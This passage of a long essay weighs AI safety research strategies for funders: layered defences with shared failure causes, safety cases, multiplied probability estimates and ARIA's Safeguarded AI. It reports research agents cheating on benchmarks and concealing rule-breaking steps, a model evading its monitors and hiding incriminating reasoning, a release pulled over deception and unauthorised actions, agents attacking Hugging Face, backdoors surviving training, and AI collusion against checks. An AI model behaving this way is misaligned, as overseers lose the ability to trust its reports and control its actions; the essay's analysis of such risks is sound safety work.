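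Many attempts can still follow only a few routes. The five agents used the same model, read the same survey of earlier work, and could see and extend one another's code. The variety of their methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while their scores rose, so they worked more like one fast team than five separate ones. The researchers also started 30 runs from different human ideas, an obvious way to push agents onto different routes, but these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves. On problems like these, variety may not matter much. It would matter more for C if the solution needed an idea that this model tends to miss.

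For the price of one hour of human work, a funder could buy about 37 agent-hours. Suppose the cost of one human attempt at C buys 37 agent attempts, each with a 0.02 chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 0.53, well above the human team's 0.2. But if one failed attempt in ten looked like a success, there would be about five false solutions for every genuine one. People would have to tell them apart, so a shortage of people who can check solutions would replace the shortage of researchers.

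Anthropic's study avoided this problem by choosing failures that already had benchmarks. Even so, monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues contrast their tasks with ones that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge, one of ARC's main goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on such tasks may look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

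Agents are therefore most useful as extra teams on the parts that a machine can check. Proof suits them best, although people still have to check that the theorem is the right one. ARC's estimators are also promising, since a funder could set hundreds of agents to try to beat random sampling on the small trained networks in *AlgZoo*. But an agent rewarded only for accuracy could beat it by extrapolating cleverly from samples. Until ARC formally defines "mechanistic", one of its researchers would have to judge whether the agent's method counts.

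## The view that effort should go to partial defences instead

The example agenda protects nobody until somebody solves part C, however many teams are working on it, but a monitor that catches four in five of an AI system's dangerous actions is useful as soon as it starts running. Some researchers therefore think most safety work should go into partial defences like this one. Progress on them is also easy to credit. If a new defence cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 8%, researchers can credit it with that reduction of two percentage points without waiting for anyone else's result.

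Google DeepMind follows a strategy of this kind, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their example of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The first line of defence is to train the model to pursue the goals its developers intend, with other AI systems helping people judge work that is too hard to judge alone. In the second, developers assume the first has failed and treat the model like a possibly disloyal employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues think good training could be enough in principle, but expect it to leave holes in practice.

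They also find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that developers can quickly add to current methods. They doubt that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. Even so, they think some of these approaches are worth funding as longer-term bets, including the formal methods that guaranteed safe AI relies on. They disagree with supporters of ambitious agendas mostly about how much to spend on each kind of work.

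### What independence is worth

Suppose a disaster happens only if three defences fail on the same occasion, and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three defences fail together 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose half of each defence's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause is present 10% of the time. In the other 90%, each defence fails with a chance of one in nine, which keeps its overall failure rate at 20%. The chance that all three fail is then

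0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101,

or 10.1%, almost 13 times the figure for independent failures.

| Number of defences | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

With partial defences, the first reduces the risk most, whereas in an agenda that needs every part, the last part to be solved adds the most. A fourth defence adds almost nothing if it shares a cause of failure with the other three. Making that shared cause half as common would reduce the chance of disaster from 10.1% to about 5.1%. Adding a fourth defence that fails half the time would do equally well, provided its failures were independent of the shared cause and of the other defences. A funder should therefore prefer this defence to one that fails only 20% of the time but shares the others' weakness.

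Dung and Mai (2025) give the same advice in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they do so 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique. With a shared cause like the one above, the ten all fail together less often than the single technique fails only if that cause produces less than about a tenth of each technique's failures.

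These failure rates are also for a single attempt. If someone could try 100 times, with an independent 0.8% chance of getting past all three defences each time, the chance of at least one success would be 55%. It would stay at 0.8% if the first failed attempt always led the developers to shut the system down. Defences that alert people are therefore worth much more than defences that only block, as long as people act on the alerts.

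### Methods that fail under the same conditions

To find out how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training or designing safe AI systems against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- *Cost*: the method is so expensive, or weakens the system so much, that developers won't use it.
- *Capability*: AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
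- *Early deception*: a model learns to fake good behaviour early in its training.
- *Collusion*: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- *Hard evaluation*: judging a piece of work is about as difficult as doing it.
- *Bad generalisation*: what a model learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

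| Method | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| Training on an AI's ratings | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost is unclear |
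| Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | Cost, bad generalisation |

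The first three methods are the easiest to add to today's models, and the same five conditions may defeat all of them. A developer who uses all three has much less protection than three independent layers would give. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because the only failure condition they share is bad generalisation. But nobody has shown that debate works in practice, or that developers can combine it with the usual way of training large models.

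Dung and Mai's analysis is a careful reading of the literature, which they call exploratory. Their table includes a condition if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure, so a small chance counts as much as a near certainty. The table is also inconsistent with their discussion in places. For example, it lists iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, the measures least like training. The overlap is therefore a good reason to doubt a stack of training methods, but it is weak evidence about whether Google DeepMind's second line of defence would fail along with the first.

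OpenAI has since published some evidence on that. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from such deliberate tests, and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions.

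In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but part of the drop may be due to monitors missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model misbehaves ten times and monitors catch eight cases, while the new one misbehaves eight times and monitors catch four. Flags have halved, but misbehaviour has fallen by only a fifth and missed cases have doubled from two to four. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so weaker monitoring probably isn't the whole explanation. But if the measure of one defence depends on another, the two can seem to confirm each other when both are getting worse.

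A single design choice could also weaken monitoring at many companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers, an architecture that can let a model do more of its reasoning inside the network, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. In the arithmetic above, such a standard would make the shared cause less likely, which could help more than adding another layer.

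One layer of defence can also weaken another. Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained to avoid setting off a monitor may learn to hide its bad behaviour from that monitor instead of stopping it.

### Whether partial defences avoid the central difficulty

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis for ARIA's programme, argued that current safety techniques bring incremental benefits but that nobody can rely on them to ensure safety, "even in combination". His two main examples were standard sets of test questions and red-teaming. Either can reveal a problem, but if neither does, developers still know very little about situations nobody tried. He would prefer a bound on the risk that holds for every plausible starting condition.

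Some experimental evidence supports his claim about combinations. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave a model a *backdoor*, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Combining training on human ratings, on examples of good behaviour and on adversarial inputs did not always remove it.

However, Dalrymple's two examples are both tests, which only cover situations that someone tried. Monitoring and access limits operate while the system is running, so they can help in situations that nobody tried beforehand. Supporters of partial defences can also accept his claim as stated, because a set of defences that cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 5% is worth having even though it doesn't ensure safety. The argument for guarantees is strongest where even 5% is far too high and no practical set of defences would bring it much lower.

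Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a different objection in a 2022 post. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to generalise very widely but its alignment doesn't generalise as well. Many of the properties that had kept it safe would then probably break. He reviewed a range of current research proposals and concluded that the field was neglecting this problem. He said he was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on the challenges he considered most central and unavoidable, not because the technical problem was extraordinarily difficult.

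The turn is a shared cause of failure. If it has a 30% chance of happening and would defeat every current defence, the risk stays at 30% or more however many of those defences are used. They might all pass every test before the turn, so passing would not be evidence against Soares's view.

The main reply is that such a turn is unlikely to come without warning. Shah and colleagues expect general capabilities to grow without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test their defences on each generation of models and find a mistaken assumption before it leads to disaster. But Shah and colleagues also think AI could greatly speed up its own development, which would leave people little time to respond.

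Events in 2026 partly support this reply. OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability before it released Astra. It then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests found more deception and more actions that users hadn't authorised, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But testing hadn't prevented OpenAI's own agents from attacking the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI responded to that incident and to Astra's growing abilities by strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment together, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Rising capability had put pressure on all three at once, as one would expect of a shared cause. None of this directly tests Soares's prediction, since the turn he describes may still be ahead.

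His argument is also a problem for agendas that need every part, because an ambitious agenda can still fail to address the central difficulty. ARC's explanations would have to keep working after a network's abilities had changed, and a proof about an AI controller's actions would depend on a world model that covered whatever a much more capable controller could do. If the turn would also defeat the finished solution, the agenda protects against the turn no better than partial defences do.

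### When the argument for safety needs every part

Developers who rely on several defences still have to show that the defences are good enough. They can do this with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and AI companies are starting to adopt them.

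Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety cases that address misalignment. Developers could argue that the model is incapable of severe harm, that they would notice and stop any attempt, that training has given it the intended goals, or that they understand its workings well enough to know that its outputs are safe. Any one of these arguments would be enough if it were sound, but each may depend on several claims. The argument from supervision, for instance, needs monitors that detect the harmful action and don't collude with the model, and people who respond in time. Shah and colleagues expect the argument from incapability to stop applying soon, and think the argument from understanding is still far off.

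On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, safer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts. Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating, containment should keep them inside isolated test environments, and live monitoring should be able to pause a run before it does harm. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

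The three pillars are layers, so a disaster happens only if all of them fail. But an argument that they fail together at most 0.8% of the time depends on four claims. The first three are that each pillar fails at most 20% of the time, and the fourth is that their failures are independent. If each claim has an independent 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 0.66.

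A single false claim defeats the whole argument but doesn't make disaster certain, because the protection weakens in stages as more claims turn out to be false. This is an important difference from an agenda that needs every part. Suppose that a pillar gives no protection if its claim is false, and that the three pillars share the cause described above if the claim of independence is false. Averaged over all the possibilities, the chance of disaster is then about 3.0%. This is almost four times the figure in the safety case, but much lower than it would be with no defences.

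Layers can also form an AND if they protect against different things. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, argues that agents need protection at most or all stages of their work, from taking in information to acting on it, because a failure at one stage can spread to the others. Suppose one defence stops 80% of attacks by users and another stops 80% of sabotage attempts by the model. A system that faces one of each has a 0.64 chance of avoiding both harms. Counting the defences as two layers against the same danger would give 0.96.

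OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) included safety cases among its new processes by November. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring while a model is in training, because it is less sure of the model's alignment then. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as more people gain access. This seems sensible, but a developer may then have fewer effective layers of defence than it can list. If alignment fails 80% of the time during training and the other two defences each fail 20% of the time, all three fail together 3.2% of the time, even if the failures are independent.

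### Funding many kinds of research

Broad funding calls let a funder support a portfolio of research agendas. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that runs the Alignment Project, have both invited proposals in many areas of alignment and safety research. Neither has to commit its whole budget to one agenda, whereas ARIA chose a single agenda, guaranteed safe AI, for its Safeguarded AI programme.

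Proposals on different subjects can still produce defences that fail in the same cases, and a panel that scores each proposal separately can easily miss this. It would rank a defence that fails 20% of the time above one that fails half the time, even if the first shared every weakness of the defences already in use. Dung and Mai suggest that researchers who describe the limitations of a safety technique should also say how far other techniques share them. A funder could ask for this on its application form.

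Scoring proposals separately also works badly for agendas that need every part. If the teams for A, B and C apply on their own, a panel that rewards a high chance of success will fund A and B and reject C, so the agenda cannot reach its goal. A broad call can avoid this by letting the teams apply together, or by funding C first and promising money for the others if C succeeds.

Different funders may also suit different kinds of work. Shah and colleagues think an AI company's main safety effort should focus on methods developers can use soon. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects take on approaches such as Scientist AI, because private laboratories are unlikely to accept the loss in performance. If companies are already paying for the cheap layers, a charity or government that also funds them may add very little.

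### When a 9% chance is worth more

Suppose a funder has 7 researcher-years, enough either to attempt the whole example agenda or to build one more defence. The agenda has a 9% chance of removing the risk completely, so on average it removes 9% of the remaining risk. The new defence is the better choice if it would remove more than 9% of it.

If there are no defences yet, the first one removes 80% of the risk and is clearly better than the agenda. But a fourth defence that shares a cause of failure with three existing ones removes only about 1% of the remaining risk. The agenda is then about eight times as valuable, assuming its solution would still work when the shared cause is present. A fourth defence that fails half the time for unrelated reasons would remove 50% of the remaining risk, which is again more than the agenda would. Even if research on that defence had only a 0.2 chance of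 success, it would remove 10% on average, slightly more than the agenda.

The 9% estimate for the agenda may also be too high, because a solution has to arrive in time and developers have to use it. If each has an independent 50% chance, the estimate falls to 2.25%. Dalrymple's most ambitious plan allowed up to 15 years to reach its goal, but Shah and colleagues think very powerful systems may exist by 2030.

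Complete solutions compare better over longer periods, because partial defences leave some risk every year. Suppose the risk of disaster is 2% a year, and a funder can either halve it or pay for an attempt at a full solution that has a 9% chance of ending it immediately. Over a century, halving the risk gives a 37% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 21% for the attempt at a full solution. Over three centuries, the figures are 5% and 9%.

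Partial defences can also make the ambitious agenda more valuable by giving it time. If a full solution would take ten years and the risk of disaster until then is 10% a year, the chance of getting that far is 35%. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to 60%, which makes the agenda's 9% worth about 70% more.

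## How to estimate the odds of the whole

The comparison between the example agenda and another layer of defence depended on the agenda having a 9% chance of success. A defence that removes 5% of the remaining risk is worse than the agenda if that chance is 9%, but better if it is 2%. Most of the disagreements described so far also grow when the whole agenda looks very unlikely to succeed. Such low estimates usually come from multiplying guesses, and people have argued for about ten years over whether this method systematically gives estimates that are too low.

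### The chain rule and the bounds

However three parts depend on each other, the *chain rule* gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

where "B given A" means that B is solved, supposing that A has been. The rule is exact. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 is the special case in which the parts are independent. The order of the parts doesn't affect the true answer, so anyone making an estimate can start with the part that is easiest to judge and then repeat the exercise in another order. Someone who gets 0.09 starting from A and 0.15 starting from C has made a mistake somewhere.

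Even when nobody knows how the parts depend on each other, their separate chances of success limit the odds of the whole. The whole still can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely part, and its chance of failure can't exceed the sum of the parts' chances of failure. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived these limits, which bear his name, in the 1930s. In the example the sum is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is more than 1 and so gives no lower limit above 0. The odds of the whole are therefore somewhere between 0 and 0.2, compared with 0.09 if the parts are independent.

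If three parts each have a 0.9 chance of success, the range for the whole is much narrower, from 0.7 to 0.9. With ten such parts, the range is 0 to 0.9, so the separate estimates do little to narrow the odds of a long agenda unless its parts are nearly certain.

### What a solved part reveals about the others

In the example of two equally likely worlds, each success made the next one more likely (0.5, then 0.82, then 0.89). Solving one part therefore provides evidence about the remaining parts, as well as leaving fewer to solve.

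We can separate these two effects. At the start, the odds that all three items succeed are 0.365. If the agenda stopped needing the first item and nobody learned anything, the odds would be 0.41. If the first item succeeds, they are 0.73. Having one item fewer therefore accounts for only 0.045 of the rise, and the other 0.32 comes from learning which world we are probably in. The 0.32 is justified only if the first item's success depended on the shared cause. A team that succeeded by simplifying the problem has learned much less about the other two items.

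Solving an easy part can't provide much evidence of this kind. The chance of C given A is P(A and C) divided by P(A), and P(A and C) can't be more than P(C). So solving A, which had a 0.9 chance, can raise C's chance from 0.2 to at most 0.22, however closely the two are connected. Solving C could in principle raise B's chance from 0.5 to 1. A funder therefore has little reason to become more hopeful about the other parts when a team finishes its most routine one.

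How the team succeeded also matters. If it found each flaw in a system only after the flaw had caused trouble, it has shown that it can make repairs, but it has also given some reason to doubt that it will foresee the next flaw. That doubt should lower the estimate for the whole agenda if the last part has to work the first time.

### Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people who multiply probabilities usually leave out this kind of updating. He named the result the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone makes an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying badly chosen probabilities.

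His main example was an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the site FiveThirtyEight. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which implies at most about a 2% chance of winning. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance at 75%. Silver's estimates for the remaining two stages implied at most 25%.

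Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis, which has three main parts:

1. People use the chance they would give each stage today, when they should suppose that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even those who know this tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing it happen.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the stages they list may not be necessary.
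3. They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. Someone who wants to be sceptical will be tempted to lengthen the list.

The third error alone can be very large. Suppose ten parts each have a 0.95 chance of success given that the earlier ones succeed, but a cautious person gives each part only 0.8. The true odds that all ten succeed are 0.60, and the person's estimate is 0.11.

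The first error can be just as serious. If Trump's six stages had behaved like items in the two-world example, his chance of passing all six would have been 0.27 at the start, even though he had a 0.5 chance of passing each stage on its own. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two would have been 0.81. These numbers are invented, so I'm wary of reading much into them, but they show how a forecaster could defend 50% for every stage and still be badly wrong about the chance of passing all six.

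Silver revised his forecast along the way. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver gave Trump a 12 or 13% chance in early January. No state had voted yet, so at least four stages remained, and four stages at 50% each would have given about 6%. Silver had apparently raised his estimates for the later stages too, but not by enough.

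Silver's own explanation also differed from Yudkowsky's. He had turned subjective odds into percentages without a statistical model, and there was little data to build one because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he had previously criticised experts for being too sure that another outsider, Herman Cain, would lose. Cain dropped out a month later, and Silver thought he had "over-learned" the lesson.

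*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as saying that 2% or 5% had been too low for Trump's chances but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Six stages, each with a chance of about 0.7, give a figure in that range. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) thought the new figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and he doubted that Silver would have produced it if Trump had lost. Wang had relied on polls, which had long pointed to Trump.

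Silver was right that a single event is a poor test of a probability. Trump's victory was six times as likely under a 12% forecast as under a 2% one, which is substantial evidence for the higher forecast in this case. But it is little evidence about whether multiplying stages generally gives answers that are too low. Settling that would take many such estimates and their outcomes, and the debate has mostly relied on a few memorable examples.

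### Why the method survives the objection

Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's posts an egregious example of the fallacy. In that post, Kaufman estimated the chance of success for *cryonics*, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. He replied to the criticism that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he knew of no other route with a realistic chance of working.

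He accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and update fully on that, and that the many "other" failure categories in his first version added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he had wanted cryonics to work. Before building the model, he had also decided what probability would be high enough for him to sign up, which is a good precaution against adjusting the numbers to suit the conclusion.

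Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. A company can estimate what fraction of a website's visitors will buy something by multiplying the fractions who get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. It works partly because the company can measure each fraction, and it counts only the people who reached that step, so each fraction is already conditional on the earlier steps. There aren't many attempts at ARC's agenda to observe, so nobody can measure what fraction get past the search for explanations.

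Later defenders of the method point out that the chain rule is true, so the product can be wrong only if one of the inputs is wrong or if the goal didn't need one of the stages. "You multiplied a lot of numbers" is therefore not much of an objection unless the critic can also point to a number that is too low or a way around one of the stages. However, if an overly cautious estimator has set every input a little too low, each may look reasonable by itself, and the errors will compound instead of cancelling.

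### Overrating plans and lists of alternatives

People have also made the opposite mistake in experiments. In 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins only 48% of the time. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet wins 52% of the time.

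People seem to have judged each sequence mainly by the chance of a single draw. Someone considering a research plan with seven parts that each look likely to work may be too confident in the plan for the same reason, and multiplying the probabilities of the parts corrects this. But Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the proportions in the bags, and the draws were independent. The experiment is good evidence that people combine known probabilities badly, but it didn't test how well they estimate unknown ones. The same person could easily overestimate an agenda's odds by gut feeling and underestimate them by multiplying cautious guesses.

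The opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy is to overestimate the odds of an outcome that can happen in many ways. Suppose someone lists ten routes to part C and gives each a 0.1 chance because it is hard to rule any of them out. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.65. If each route's true chance is 0.02, it is only 0.18, and an obstacle shared by the routes would lower it further. The error is harder to catch because people rarely write this calculation down. They say that something can happen in many ways, which leaves the impression that it is likely.

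### Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk

Both kinds of error are possible in the best-known estimate of this type about AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

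| Premise | Chance |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
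| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and warned that his premises might be more correlated than he had allowed for, and that adding premises tends to lower the result. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. He still broke the question into premises because a direct forecast can hide how many things have to happen, and because a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

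As a check, he tried a three-premise version and versions about avoiding catastrophe. They gave the same answer, but he didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. With low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure was "much too low". His own estimate used only three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He also thought Carlsmith had the structure backwards, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

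For someone who gives middling probabilities, choosing whether to list requirements for catastrophe or for survival nearly determines the answer. Six requirements at 0.6 each imply about a 5% chance of catastrophe if they are requirements for catastrophe, and about 95% if they are requirements for survival. Being able to write down either list doesn't make its structure correct. If the same person gets both answers, those answers depend more on the list than on the world.

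Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. A group of superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments, later gave about 1% for the same set of premises. Companies now have obvious incentives to build AI agents that make plans, so the second premise looks more likely to be true than it did, but raising it from 80% to 100% would increase the original product only from 5.1% to 6.4%. The main unresolved disagreement is over the third, fourth and fifth premises. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made dangerous failures easier to imagine, although it did far less than $1 trillion of damage.

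### A ten-step estimate of transformative AI

In 2023, Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2043, which they defined as AI that could do nearly all valuable human work at the cost of a person or less. They split the estimate into ten steps, including a 60% chance of inventing the necessary algorithms, a 16% chance of running the equivalent of a human worker for less than $25 an hour, and a 60% chance of building cheap, capable robots. Multiplying these and the other steps, which included avoiding delays from war and regulation, gave 0.4%.

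One critic argued that such an estimate is almost certainly too low. He supposed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six stages, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50%, which leaves only an 8% chance of underestimating none of them. His 8% is itself a product of six guesses, and he ignores the possibility that an overestimate at one stage makes up for an underestimate at another.

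A better objection is that success at one step makes success at others more likely. If researchers had invented AI that learned faster than people, it would probably speed up work on robots and computer chips. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer said their probabilities were conditional, but 60% for the robots seems rather low for a world in which such AI already exists.

We don't yet know whether this estimate is right either, since 2043 is 17 years away. Even if running costs were certain to fall below $25 an hour, the estimate would rise only to 2.5%. The probabilities of the ten steps would have to average about 93% to give even odds for the whole. So a low estimate for such a demanding goal isn't absurd. But recent progress is evidence about several of the steps at once, so changing one input isn't enough to account for it.

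### What connects the parts of an alignment agenda

For alignment agendas, it is fairly easy to list causes that could link the parts, and some of them work in opposite directions.

| Possible cause | Effect on the parts |
|---|---|
| Trained networks have compact structure | Helps ARC to find explanations and to build estimators that use them |
| Good AI research assistance arrives in time | Helps with proofs, specifications and world models |
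| One team is unusually skilled | Helps with every part that the team attempts |
| A world model is very detailed | Makes the model more accurate but proofs about it harder |
| The definition of an explanation is very permissive | Makes it more likely that explanations exist but harder for an estimator to use them |
| Few people are qualified | Puts the parts in competition for the same researchers |

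The second cause is complicated because the AI progress that provides better research assistance may also bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time to finish. An estimate that assumes a fixed deadline will miss this.

An estimate can be much too high if it ignores the trade-off between a world model's accuracy and how easily plans can be verified with it. Suppose a detailed model has a 0.6 chance of being accurate enough, but only a 0.2 chance that anyone can verify plans with it. For a simple model, the chances are 0.2 and 0.8. The whole then has a 0.12 chance of success with the detailed model and a 0.16 chance with the simple one. But if a funder asks modelling experts about the model and verification experts about the proofs, each group may assume the version that suits its own work. The funder would then multiply 0.6 by 0.8 and get 0.48, three times the best chance available.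 Yudkowsky described the opposite error, in which multiplying separate estimates gives a result that is too low.

Another connection comes from disagreement between people. Suppose a sceptical funder thinks each of an agenda's three parts has a 0.3 chance, while the researchers think each has a 0.9 chance. The funder gives the researchers a 25% chance of being right, and considers the parts independent on either view. The first part then has a 0.45 chance. If it succeeds, the researchers' view becomes more credible, and the second part's chance rises to 0.60. After two successes, the third part's chance is 0.75. The odds of the whole are

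0.45 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20,

more than double the 0.09 that the funder would get by using 0.45 each time. The funder doesn't need to know why the researchers are right in order to make this update. But doing it in advance is difficult, because it means supposing that people whose arguments seem unconvincing will turn out to understand the problem better.

### A way to make the estimate

A reasonable procedure would catch most of the errors above, though the estimates would still be guesses. The running example, with chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, shows how it works.

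1. *Guess the odds of the whole before listing the parts.* Suppose the guess is 0.25. Also decide in advance how high the odds must be to justify funding. If the goal is worth 100 researcher-years and the attempts take 7, the threshold is 0.07.

2. *Fix one version of the plan.* Say what would count as solving each part and by when, and make sure that everyone is estimating for the same world model or the same kind of explanation. Remove any part that the goal could do without.

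3. *Choose the most important shared cause and estimate the parts with and without it.* Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that good AI research assistance arrives in time. With it, the chances of A, B and C are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.35. Without it, they are 0.85, 0.3 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, but the odds of the whole are now 0.5 × 0.233 + 0.5 × 0.013 = 0.12, up from 0.09. If two parts work against each other, estimate them together as one part.

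4. *Add the chance of reaching the goal some other way.* If there is a 0.02 chance of reaching it without solving all three parts, the total is 0.14.

5. *Compare the result with the first guess.* Here the guess of 0.25 can't be right if the other numbers are, because the listed parts can't contribute more than C's 0.2 and the other ways add only 0.02. Either C is more promising than the estimate suggests, or the guess was too high. If the guess had been 0.18, both figures could be reasonable and the difference would be a fair indication of the uncertainty.

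6. *Look for probabilities that are there only because they feel modest.* Describe the agenda again with fewer parts, or ask what would have to happen for it to fail. If a part has a 0.8 chance, someone should be able to describe the one case in five in which it fails.

7. *Change the most doubtful number and see whether the decision changes.* Halving C's chance in both worlds lowers the total from 0.14 to about 0.08, which is still just above the threshold. Without the 0.02 for other ways, it would fall to 0.06 and the funder should decline. A decision that depends on 0.02 for routes nobody has described is a good reason to find out more about C first.

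8. *Estimate everything again when a result comes in.* If B succeeds, the chance that good AI assistance has arrived or will arrive in time rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and C's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.26. If B succeeded for a reason that has nothing to do with AI assistance, C's chance should stay where it was.

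## How one funder revalued the parts: Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to revise its estimates of what the parts of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme are worth. The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts, and within two years ARIA had cancelled one, redirected another and changed the programme's goal.

### Three claims to refute

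David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would work out what another AI's actions would do in the real world and allow only those within agreed limits. ARIA said the aim was to provide guarantees like those people already expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The programme had one part each for tooling, machine learning and applications. The tooling would provide languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and the machine learning would provide AI systems that could write all three. Dalrymple meant each part to refute a claim that sceptics make about guaranteed safety.

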